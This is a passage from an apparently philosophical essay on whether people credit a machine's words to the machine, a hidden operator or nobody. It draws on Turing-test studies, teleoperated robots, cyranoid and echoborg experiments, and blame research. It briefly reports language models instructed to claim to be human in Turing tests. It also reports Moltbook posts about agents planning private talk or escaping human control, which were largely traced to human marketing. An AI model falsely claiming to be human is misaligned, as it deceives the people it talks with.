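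Such a reply comes partly from the person who receives it. Weizenbaum supplied the pattern of the question, and the visitor supplied the worry and the shoulder. A machine that repeats people's remarks back to them can seem attentive because the remarks are about what is on their minds. Users can easily expose its dependence on their remarks by asking for an opinion instead of talking about themselves, because they get no substantive answer.

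### Language models against people

The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen first reported in 2025 that language models had passed a three-party Turing test. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), concludes that judges did no better than chance, and sometimes worse, against three suitably instructed models. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. The first two involved 126 students in San Diego and 158 people from an online survey platform. Each judge had five minutes to chat with a person and a program on a split screen, and then had to say which was the person.

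If the program and the person were equally convincing, judges would pick the program as the human half the time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. When the instructions said only that this was a Turing test, the figures fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa. Judges picked ELIZA in 23% of its games and GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, in 21%. With 205 new participants and fifteen minutes instead of five, judges picked GPT-5 in 59% of its games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

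The researchers chose the character, as Aunt Bertha's programmers did, but unlike those programmers they didn't write its lines, so they don't deserve the credit for a good reply. They did contribute a good idea of what people find human. Bergen told Dolan that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what it would take to appear that way.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tried to remove this contribution by having the model write its own instructions. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote instructions to play a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who forgets details, sometimes dodges questions and claims to be human if asked. The experimenters added only that each answer should be about as long as the human's. They expected the model to fail, because there is less Finnish than English text to train a model on and everyday spoken Finnish differs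 markedly from the formal language.

The model passed the test. The 36 games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong, and three were too unsure to count. With so few games, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for the judges. The reasons judges gave after each question are more revealing than the final score. They cited colloquial language 23 times, always as a sign of a person. They were right twice and wrong 15 times, with six undecided, because the model had written the colloquial answer in most cases.

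In one of these exchanges, the judge asked what advice each respondent would give their ten-year-old self. One said not to worry so much about what others think. The other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at eighteen. The judge chose the first because it was missing a comma and used a casual verb form. Judges did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal life or probed for known weaknesses of language models, though the evidence for probing was borderline.

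These experiments show that many judges rely on signs that no longer separate people from programs. Jones and Bergen's judges also tended to treat minor typing errors, gaps in knowledge and an informal tone as signs of a person. Judges who use these standards may mistake a careful typist for a program, or a program with good enough instructions for a person. The results don't show that the models have the beliefs or feelings they describe. A model told to play a tired Finnish student will mention a bad night's sleep whether or not anything in it could be tired, just as Otto will complain about his shoulder.

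Segersven and Henttonen think critics such as Block and Searle underestimate how much competence fluent conversation takes. They treat the test as a measure of whether an imitator can pass as a member of a particular group, which usually requires knowledge that people pick up by living in that group. This is a sensible use for the test, but it doesn't answer Block or Searle, since both assumed a machine whose conversation was faultless.

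### Recognising a particular person

Most Turing tests check whether a human is behind the words. To know whose thoughts a machine expresses, we may also need to know which human. Wellyanto and colleagues designed a game in which a judge chats with two hidden participants. One is, or stands in for, somebody the judge knows, and the other is an impostor. They built a language-model system to imitate one member of their team, using ten years of that person's private messages, and tested it on 20 friends and colleagues.

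In the rounds that set the system against the real person, 13 of 20 judges correctly picked the person. In another ten rounds, the system took the person's place against a friend who tried to imitate that person, and seven judges picked the system. Guessing could easily have produced either result (p = 0.26 and p = 0.34).

The rules kept the game on topics such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper roof. They barred questions like what the judge had given the person for a birthday, which would have made the game too easy. Someone who really suspected an impostor would ask those questions. Such questions work less well if the impostor has the target's old messages, and they can't reveal whether the right person is typing now or recorded the answer years ago.

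### Who is running the robot?

A judge can also use a robot's voice as evidence. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that listen and reply in speech, and none passed. Listeners accepted up to 87% of real human dialogue as human in English and up to 70% in Chinese. They were less convinced by synthetic voices reading scripts that closely resembled real conversations. A voice can therefore reveal a machine when its words would not. A person may also sound like a machine if a loudspeaker delivers her words in a synthetic voice.

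Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025), in *AI or Human?*, tested this with IVO, a two-armed robot in a Barcelona laboratory. Much like our reception robot, IVO could be controlled by either a person or a language model. Visitors asked it about a fictional university building and, in a second task, decided whether to hand it a package. They did each task twice, once with the robot moving only its arm and once with it moving around. Hidden human operators typed their replies, so the robot spoke in the same voice whoever was in control. It also used the same movement software. Each of the 34 visitors met only one kind of operator and made four judgements.

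Visitors correctly identified the robot's operator in 71 of 136 judgements (52%), close to the rate expected from guessing. They answered "AI" about three quarters of the time, so they were right in 53 of the 68 cases where the language model ran the robot, but in only 18 of the 68 where a person did. With a human operator, they were also less accurate the more confident they felt.

Each person made four of the 136 judgements, so they provide less independent evidence than judgements from 136 separate people would. There were only two operators, and they had to stick to a document about the building, which may have made them sound mechanical. Still, a visitor who hears only a helpful synthetic voice has no good reason to rule out a human operator.

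### React to This

Zhang, Etesam and Lim (2025) proposed a nonverbal test in *React to This (RTT)*. A judge spends one minute with an embodied character, then says whether it was autonomous or teleoperated (controlled remotely by a person). An autonomous character passes if most judges believe that a person was controlling it. In Turing's test, by contrast, a human is always present and the judge has to find them.

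In a first trial, 20 adults each spent one minute with each of six animated characters on a large television screen. The characters were a human, a robot, a penguin, a fish, a banana and a toilet. A person controlled all of them, using cameras that tracked face and upper-body movements. The experimenters told participants that the characters were autonomous and didn't understand language. Participants bent down to see whether a character would copy them, moved from side to side to see whether it would follow, tried to peel the banana, and threw pretend punches.

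In interviews afterwards, eight of the 20 people said they had suspected that a person controlled at least one character, and nine thought all the characters were fully autonomous. Four people suspected the human character because it reacted the most and the fastest. Nobody suspected the banana or the toilet, possibly because people expected little of them.

The trial had no autonomous characters, and participants had been told what to believe, so it can't show how well people tell a person from a program. But participants drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Some took fast reactions as a sign of a person, while one took them as a sign of a program. Two believed that any interaction with a computer must be pre-programmed. Network faults also caused long delays unrelated to anyone's thinking.

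A judge who succeeded would find out who controls the character, but not who has the feelings it displays. The penguin may stagger when a participant pretends to punch it, but Zhang and colleagues note that the operator feels no pain. She has seen the punch and is acting, just as the reception desk operator is acting when she makes Otto rub his shoulder.

### Keeping borrowed answers out

A machine can give convincing answers about conscious experience by repeating what people have said about it. In 2017, the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a test that tries to prevent this. Engineers would keep an artificial intelligence away from the internet and from what people have said about consciousness while they developed and tested it. Examiners would ask whether it thinks of itself as anything other than its physical self. They would then see how readily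 it grasped ideas such as swapping bodies or surviving death. The most impressive result would be if it came up with such ideas unprompted.

The reasoning is that people easily understand ideas such as the afterlife because they know firsthand what experience is like. A machine that developed similar ideas without access to human accounts of experience could not have copied them from people. Failing the test would be weak evidence that a machine lacks experience, since babies presumably feel pain but can't discuss the afterlife. A hidden human operator would pass immediately, so the test must isolate the machine from people as well as from their writing.

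The main objection is that a system isolated well enough for the test may lack the language needed to take it. Ordinary speech is full of remarks about how things look, what hurts and what someone secretly wants. The machine may not understand the questions if engineers leave these remarks out, but it may build its answers from them if they are left in. Current language models were trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so it is too late to test them this way.

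Engineers could perhaps train a machine on a small language with no words for experience and see what words it adds. But even if it invented a word for experience, we would need to know why. A robot might detect that its shoulder joint is overloaded without access to how it detects this. It might then coin a word for a condition that it can recognise but can't describe any further. Some functionalists would count this as the beginning of an experience. Block could accept that nobody had supplied the word and still doubt that the robot feels anything.

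### Evidence beyond the conversation

The most direct way to check where a machine's answers come from, beyond talking to it, is to switch off its network connection or take it into a room that blocks radio signals. If the machine goes on answering just as well, no remote operator is choosing its words. If it falls silent, its answers may have come from an operator or from a program running in a distant data centre. The check doesn't detect recordings stored in the machine. A trickster could also defeat the check by hiding a person inside the machine, as in the Turk, or by installing a simpler program that takes over when the connection fails.

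A very fast reply can sometimes rule out an operator. Nobody can listen to a question and type two hundred words in two seconds, although an operator could press a button that plays a prepared answer. A slow reply proves very little, because it is easy to make a program wait. In the Barcelona study, the robot's language model imitated typing by waiting one second plus about 0.3 seconds per character, or about 19 seconds for 60 characters. Visitors gave slowness as a reason for their judgement 53 times when the model was answering and 37 times when a person was. A recording may start suspiciously fast, but its owner can add a pause too.

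Turing thought that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. An operator with a calculator avoids this problem, and a machine can fake human slowness and errors. In one of Turing's examples, a witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives an answer that is 100 too small.

Repeating a question works best against recordings. A machine with only one suitable clip will play it again word for word, whereas an operator would probably ask why the visitor keeps repeating himself. The makers can defeat this test by recording several versions of an answer or by having the program avoid clips it has just played, as the makers of the Gutter interviews did. A follow-up question is harder to prepare for because it depends on the previous answer. Neither method reveals an operator unless she loses patience, and a program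 could imitate impatience too.

Questions about today's events can expose an old recording too, unless its makers keep it up to date. A language model without access to recent information will also fail, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the machine is playing a recording. A better test is to ask about something that has just happened in the lobby, such as what a passing guest dropped. A correct answer shows that someone or something is observing the lobby now, but not whether it is an operator or a program with a camera.

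Logs and inspection can expose both remote operators and recordings. A connection log may show that a person took control at 10.14, and the company's payroll may show that it employs forty operators. An engineer who examines the machine may find a folder of sound files. But companies can refuse access, delete records or keep the operators on another firm's payroll. Even accurate logs may not settle the harder cases. If an operator typed three words and the software expanded them into an apology, the investigator needs both versions to tell which parts came from the operator.

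Another check follows from the causal argument for crediting an operator. Investigators could tell the suspected operator, out of the robot's hearing, that the café has run out of soup, and then have a visitor ask the robot about lunch. If the robot says the soup has run out, and it couldn't have learned this any other way, the operator's knowledge is affecting its answers. An operator who guesses what the investigators are doing can defeat the check by withholding the news. The check wouldn't expose a recording, but investigators could test for one by changing something in front of the robot and repeating the question.

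### Nate, NEO and Moltbook

In three well-known cases from 2025 and 2026, people turned out to be doing work that others might have credited to a machine. None of these cases was discovered by questioning the machine.

Nate was a shopping app that promised to use artificial intelligence to complete purchases on other companies' websites. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that the app was automated, when its automation rate was effectively zero. According to the charges, hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. The technology news site *The Information* had reported on the manual work in 2022. A customer had little chance of noticing, because an order looks the same whether a program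 or a person fills in the form. If the allegations are true, the contractors understood the pages and chose what to click to carry out the customer's wish to buy something.

When the company 1X began taking orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025, it said that owners could schedule a remote employee to guide the robot through chores it couldn't yet do alone. Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried the robot before the launch and reported that a person wearing a virtual-reality headset had controlled everything she saw it do. An owner who has booked a remote session knows that someone is watching through the robot's cameras, but a guest may not, and could easily credit the robot with the operator's careful handling of a glass.

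Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for someone. Screenshots of agents apparently planning to talk in private spread widely. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, looked into three of the most popular and reported that two were linked to the accounts of people marketing messaging apps for AI agents, and that the third showed a post that didn't exist. The security company Wiz then found that the site had left its database exposed. Wiz reported that about 17,000 people were behind some 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site couldn't check whether an "agent" was really an AI.

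These findings don't show that people wrote most of the posts. An agent might write a post by itself, expand a sentence from its owner or publish his words unchanged, and the three results could look identical. If an owner wrote a post about longing to escape human control and had his agent publish it, probably nobody felt that longing. The owner may only have wanted people to share a screenshot of the post.

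Players of online games have faced the same confusion for much longer. Neumann and colleagues describe people, many of them young and in China or South Korea, who earned virtual money by repeating simple moves that game companies had made too unpredictable for programs. Other players would start a chat with characters they found suspicious. Conversation could help identify these workers, who were humans doing what looked like a machine's work, because they hadn't prepared to talk and often knew little English.

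### Does the law require disclosure?

The best-known disclosure laws deal with machines that people might mistake for humans. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. California's law on bots, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It defines a bot as an automated account where all or almost all of the posts or actions are not the result of a person. A robot whose operator chooses every word seems to fall outside both laws, although the European one might apply if a language model rewrites what the operator types. Other laws can apply when a company presents a person as a machine, but only for other reasons. Prosecutors charged Nate's founder,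 for example, with deceiving investors. US consumer law also forbids misleading customers about a product in ways that matter to their decisions. European data-protection law generally requires companies to tell people who receives their personal data, which could include an operator watching through a robot's camera. None of these laws gives visitors a general right to know that a robot is speaking someone else's words.

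## Whom do people credit with the mind when they meet such a machine?

Unlike judges in a Turing test, most visitors to a reception desk do not look for signs that a machine is answering, and nobody asks them to decide whose thoughts they are hearing. Psychologists have studied what people assume in such situations, and some of the most useful experiments replace the robot with a person who repeats words from another source.

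### People who speak another person's words

In 1977 the social psychologist Stanley Milgram began working with people who repeated words that someone else fed to them by radio. He called them "cyranoids", after the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which a poet tells an inarticulate nobleman what to say to the woman he is courting. The speaker wears a hidden earpiece and repeats each phrase while listening to the next. People can do this with unfamiliar speech in their own language at a delay of as little as a quarter of a second. Milgram died in 1984 without publishing this work. In *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication*, Corti (2015) pieces it together from Milgram's papers at Yale.

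In *The Body That Speaks*, Gillespie and Corti (2016) classify such hybrids by whether the body is mechanical, virtual or human, and whether the speech comes from a person or a program. Our reception robot with its operator has a mechanical body and a human source. A cyranoid also has a human source, but its body belongs to another person, who has a mind of his own but does not choose the words he speaks.

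In his first pilot study, Milgram supplied the words for four speakers in conversations with 20 adults. Afterwards, none of the adults agreed with a statement that their partner had been repeating radio messages. Some felt a sense of loss when they learned that the person they had got to know did not exist. In a filmed demonstration, a woman refused to believe Milgram when he told her the truth about her partner, who then showed her the radio.

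For a second pilot, Milgram spoke through boys of 11 and 12 while panels of teachers interviewed them to judge their intelligence. On average, the teachers placed one boy, Jason, at twelfth-grade level in art when he repeated Milgram's words and at eighth-grade level when he spoke for himself. In social studies the difference was smaller, with Jason at tenth-grade level when he repeated Milgram's words and ninth when he spoke for himself. Milgram had hoped for questions about Freud or Darwin, but some teachers asked only about fractions and parts of speech. When he asked the teachers afterward to identify a very unusual feature of the interviews, no one came close to guessing it, though one had noticed an earpiece and thought the boy might be hard of hearing.

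The first pilot had no comparison group, and Milgram reported the second mostly through selected remarks. Corti and Alex Gillespie ran more careful versions in London, published as *Revisiting Milgram's cyranoid method*. In their first study, 40 adults each talked for ten minutes with a man they took to be another participant. He spoke for himself with half of them and repeated the words of a woman in another room with the other half. Of the 20 people who heard his own words, 19 agreed that he had spoken his own thoughts, as did 17 of the 20 who heard the woman's. Nobody in either group agreed that he had been repeating radio messages. The groups were too small to rule out a modest difference between them, but most listeners in both credited the thoughts to the man in front of them.

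### The boy and the professor

The second London study used a 12-year-old actor and a 37-year-old professor of social psychology. Seventy-two adults took part in panels of three to five, and each panel interviewed either the boy or the professor for 20 minutes about science, literature and politics. In some interviews he spoke for himself, and in others the boy repeated the professor's words or the professor repeated the boy's.

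Each of these four conditions had 18 people, and in each, exactly one person agreed that the speaker had been repeating radio messages. He hadn't been doing so in two of the conditions, so these few answers are no sign that anyone noticed the trick. Slate (2014) reported that people who met the professor speaking the boy's answers found him rather slow for a grown man who lived in Britain. He got a question about Margaret Thatcher wrong and couldn't name recent prime ministers, but nobody seemed to suspect that the answers were someone else's.

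The interviewers' assumptions also affected what they heard. Their questions averaged 2.04 on a five-point difficulty scale when the boy spoke for himself and 2.64 when he answered through the professor. The professor's turns averaged 72 words when he spoke for himself but only 17 when he spoke through the boy, and raters who didn't know the conditions found the answers he gave through the boy less sophisticated.

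This makes the study harder to interpret as a comparison of bodies, because the words changed too. It also suggests why a listener's mistake can persist. An interviewer who takes a professor for a child asks easy questions, so a bright child could have given most of the answers. Similarly, a guest who assumes that our reception robot is a simple program might ask it only about breakfast, and never learn that a woman with a degree in history is answering.

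People who know that a speaker is repeating someone else's words may not attribute those words to the speaker. Andrea Martin, a graduate student of Milgram's, showed people a video of a man giving typically liberal or conservative answers. She told some viewers that he was only repeating another person's words, and expected them to attribute the political views to him anyway. According to Corti, Martin's results did not support this prediction. The evidence is weak, because the experiment was an unpublished master's thesis and its viewers watched a recording instead of having a conversation. Still, it gives no reason to think that the cyranoid illusion survives disclosure.

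### People who speak a chatbot's words

In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) replaced the hidden person with a chatbot and called the result an "echoborg", a person who says aloud what a program has written. This reverses our reception desk example, because the body is human and conscious while the words come from software.

The first experiment was a Turing test in which 41 judges typed messages to a person and to a chatbot called Cleverbot. About half the judges read the replies on a screen. The rest faced two women who spoke the replies aloud. All 21 judges who read the replies identified the human source, as did 18 of the 20 who heard them. But on a scale from 1 to 10, Cleverbot's average rating for seeming human rose from 2.14 on the screen to 4.05 when a woman spoke for it, even though the judges knew that the words were not her own. The human source's rating did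 not rise.

In the second experiment, the experimenters told 58 people that their partner would either give a chatbot's words or imitate a chatbot while making up the words. In fact, the words always came from a chatbot. Of the 30 people who read the replies on a screen, 11 thought that a person was imitating a chatbot. Of the 28 who sat opposite a woman, 22 thought so. When the words left room for doubt, people usually attributed them to the woman they could see.

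The 41 people in the third experiment expected a ten-minute conversation with another participant, with no mention of chatbots. Of the 21 who read the replies on a screen, 14 said afterwards that they seemed to have been talking to a computer or robot, compared with 3 of the 20 who met an echoborg. But 15 of those 20 suspected that she was acting or giving scripted answers. Several thought the study was about how people treat someone who is shy, has a disability or ignores social norms.

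The teachers who met Jason thought they knew whose ideas they were hearing. People who met an echoborg were often unsure, but they looked for a human explanation for what seemed strange. If the echoborg was following a script, someone else had written it, so some listeners may have correctly guessed that the thoughts weren't hers but still credited them to a person.

The echoborg's words came from several sources. Cleverbot draws on its earlier conversations with people on the internet, so a stranger may once have typed some of the lines that the woman spoke. The experimenters also fixed a few answers so that Cleverbot would consistently identify itself as Kim, a psychology student from London. A listener who believed this credited the woman with a biography that the experimenters had made up.

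Corti and Gillespie published these experiments in 2015, years before current language models, and their echoborgs took about four to six seconds on average to reply. An echoborg that spoke for a current language model would probably arouse less suspicion, because these models do well in Turing tests.

### Changing only what people believe

An echoborg differs from a chat window in many ways besides what people believe about the source of the words. To isolate the effect of that belief, experimenters have to show everyone the same behaviour but tell them different things about where it comes from.

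In *Beliefs about the Minds of Others Influence How We Process Sensory Information*, Wykowska, Wiese and colleagues (2014) did this with a picture of a robot's face. The robot's eyes moved left or right, and about half a second later the letter F or T appeared on one side. Participants pressed a key to show which letter it was. They knew that the robot's gaze did not predict where the letter would appear. People often respond a little faster to something that appears where a face is already looking, because the gaze draws their attention there.

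In the most relevant experiment, 28 people each did the task twice. Before one session they read that a human was moving the robot's eyes in real time, and before the other that a program was moving them according to a fixed template. In fact, both sessions used the same picture of the robot, and the gaze cues were photographs edited to shift its irises.

When participants believed that a human controlled the robot's eyes, they responded to a letter in 408 milliseconds if it was on the side the robot was looking at and 411 if it was on the other side. When they believed that a program controlled the eyes, they took 410 and 409 milliseconds. Similarly, a brain response about a tenth of a second after the letter appeared was stronger for letters on the side the robot was looking at only when participants believed that a human was in control.

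A difference of three milliseconds is too small for a visitor to notice. It is also hard to explain as an attempt to please the experimenters, since nobody can deliberately respond three milliseconds faster. The interpretation is more doubtful. Wykowska and colleagues conclude that people attend to a gaze when they treat the gazer as an agent with a mind, but participants had read that a human's eye movements were passing through the robot, so they may have credited the mind to that human and not to the robot.

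*Avatars versus Agents* (Fox, Ahn and colleagues, 2015) combined 32 studies in which people believed that either a person or a computer controlled a virtual character. Overall, characters had more influence when people believed a person controlled them. This belief mattered more when people were competing or cooperating with the character than when the task was neutral. It also mattered more in studies where a person controlled the character, whatever participants had been told, than in studies where a computer always did.

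That last result suggests that the effect of belief may depend on behaviour. Perhaps people who think they are dealing with a person pay attention to small signs of understanding, and a real operator gives them more of these signs. However, studies with human operators may have differed from the others in many other ways, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

The effect of believing that a human is answering is easier to see when a machine's replies are sympathetic. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described emotional situations from their own lives and received replies written by a language model. The researchers labelled some replies as human and others as AI. People found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when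 they believed a human had written them. Those who suspected that AI had helped write a reply labelled as human rated it lower.

The label made the most difference to replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them. This would make sense if readers can judge understanding from the words alone. A reply that correctly explains why a friend's silence was hurtful seems perceptive whoever wrote it. But if a reply says the writer's heart is heavy, readers have to decide whether the writer has feelings at all, and they rely on the label to do so. The human label led people to give more credit for feelings, even though no human had felt them when writing the reply.

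### Do people respond to the cues or to a person they believe in?

*Avatars and Computer-Mediated Communication* (Fox, 2018) draws on two frameworks that explain these results differently. According to the first, "computers as social actors", people respond to social cues, such as a voice, a face or a turn in conversation, largely without thinking about what produced them. In experiments by the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues in the 1990s, people who had worked with a computer rated its performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when another one did. They seemed to be sparing its feelings, although they denied that they would be polite to a machine.

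The other framework is the model of social influence in digital environments, which the psychologist Jim Blascovich and his colleagues developed. In this model, a virtual character's influence depends both on how realistically it behaves and on how strongly people believe that a person controls it. Someone may be embarrassed by what a crude cartoon figure says if he thinks a friend controls it, but if he thinks a program does, the figure may have to behave very realistically to embarrass him. In the model, automatic reactions, such as flinching, can require less realism or belief than deliberate ones.

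The echoborg Turing test fits the first account well, because a human body made Cleverbot seem more human to judges who knew that the body had no part in choosing the words. Some behavior in a study by Zhang and colleagues fits it too. Participants spent a minute with animated characters that the experimenters had described as autonomous. Some complimented the penguin on its scarf, and some copied a character's grooming movements without seeming to notice. The experimenters had asked them to test the characters socially, which may explain the compliments but not the copying. However, some participants suspected a hidden operator, so even the copying doesn't prove that belief was irrelevant.

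But if the first account means that belief makes no difference at all, the results of Wykowska, Rubin and their colleagues count against it, because their participants saw the same cues and responded differently depending on what they believed. The meta-analysis of 32 studies also supports an effect of belief. People may still respond socially to the cues when they believe a program is in control, and respond more when they think a person is there.

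In *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, Corti and Gillespie (2016) had people talk to Cleverbot either through a screen or through a woman who spoke its words. Only some of the people knew in advance that a program would produce the replies. The researchers counted how often people tried to repair misunderstandings, for example by asking what a remark meant. People did this less when they read the replies on a screen or knew that a program had produced them. They did it most when they sat opposite the woman and assumed that she was speaking for herself.

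A visitor who knows that a recording is playing may still nod at it because it has a face and a pleasant voice, but he is unlikely to ask it to explain itself if he knows that nobody can hear him. I think this is the best reason not to explain people's responses by cues alone or beliefs alone.

Experiments also appear to disagree partly because they measure different things. Some measure social responses, which are things people do or feel, such as following a gaze, being polite or trying to repair a misunderstanding. Others measure explicit attributions, which are what people say when someone asks them who thought of the words or whether the machine understands them. The two can differ in the same person, as when Nass's participants were polite to a computer but denied that anyone would be.

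A single questionnaire can mix judgments of whether a partner is human with judgments of how human-like the partner's behavior is. In the echoborg experiment with unsuspecting participants, only three people thought they had been talking to a computer or robot, yet participants rated how human-like their partner seemed at just 2.7 out of 10 on average. They presumably believed the woman in the room was human and were rating how she behaved. Their rating was no higher than the average from people who had used a screen (2.95), most of whom had suspected a computer. People in the room with her also felt less comfortable, with an average comfort rating of 3.44 against 5.52 for those using a screen. Being with a person made the strange remarks more awkward, perhaps because people expect more understanding from one another than from a chat window.

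De Santis and Rizzi (2025) coined the word "noosemia" for the tendency to attribute thoughts and an inner life to generative AI because it uses language so well, even when it has no face or body. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea, but it makes a useful comparison between users and the audience at a magic show, who know that there is a trick but are still amazed. The comparison separates being impressed from being fooled, since a user may feel that a chatbot has understood her and still sincerely say that it understands nothing.

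### Who gets the blame?

People also blame machines, and their blame may not match how they respond to the machines socially or what mental states they say the machines have. In *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) had 40 students play a scavenger hunt with a robot called Robovie, which wrongly told them that they hadn't done well enough to win a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than they would a person but more than they would a vending machine.

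Hidden operators were controlling Robovie, and the researchers had planned its mistake about the score. The students blamed the robot, which was sensible given what they knew, but the researchers had wronged them.

People who know that humans and machines share a task divide the blame according to how much each seems to decide. In an experiment by Kim and Hinds (2006), *Who Should I Blame?*, people gave a robot more credit and blame when it was more autonomous, and gave less to themselves and the other people involved. This suggests that a guest who learns that an operator chose a reception robot's words would shift blame from the robot to the operator. The experiment did not test this prediction, since it varied the robot's autonomy and did not reveal a hidden operator.

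In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied cars that a human and a machine drive together. People read about crashes in which the human, the machine or both had made an error. When only one had made an error, people blamed that one more. When both had, people blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

This could be unfair to an operator who has little control over her software. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose the operator's message tells a guest that the lift is broken, and the software adds that it will be working again in ten minutes. A guest who then waits half an hour is right to blame her a little if she saw the added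 words and let them stand, but not if the software never showed them to her.

People can also blame those who had no relevant thought. If the robot promises a late checkout that the hotel then refuses, the guest can reasonably blame the company, the principal in Goffman's sense, even if a program produced the promise and none of the staff considered it.

### Can observers settle whose mind it is?

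The experiments with cyranoids and echoborgs are useful because the experimenters knew where the words came from and the listeners didn't. The teachers attributed Milgram's ideas to Jason, and many people attributed Cleverbot's replies to a woman who had no part in composing them. These listeners couldn't have learned the true source from their own reactions alone, however strong or sincere.

Agreement among listeners wouldn't show that they are right. If 18 people all take a professor for a dim man because he is repeating a child's answers, they are all making the same mistake. Automatic responses can't settle the question either, because they too can depend on false beliefs. In the gaze experiment, people's attention followed a robot's eyes more readily because they had been told a human was controlling it, although no human was.

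Disclosure removes some of these mistakes but not all. If the hotel puts up a sign saying that a person in another city chooses the robot's words, guests will have good reason to credit her with understanding their questions, but they still won't know from it whether the ache in the robot's shoulder is hers, Otto's or nobody's. A sign saying that a language model is answering would identify the source correctly but leave open whether the model believes or feels anything. Rubin and colleagues found that people give less credit for empathy when they see such a label. They may correctly recognise that a program can't care about them, or they may be prejudiced against programs, and their ratings would look the same either way.

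Interpretivists hold that having a belief depends on what an ideal interpreter with suitable information would attribute, so their view does not give more authority to observers who lack that information. The teachers did not know that a professor was talking through a radio. An interpreter who knew this would want to find out what the professor thought, and she would learn very little about that from how impressed the teachers were with Jason.
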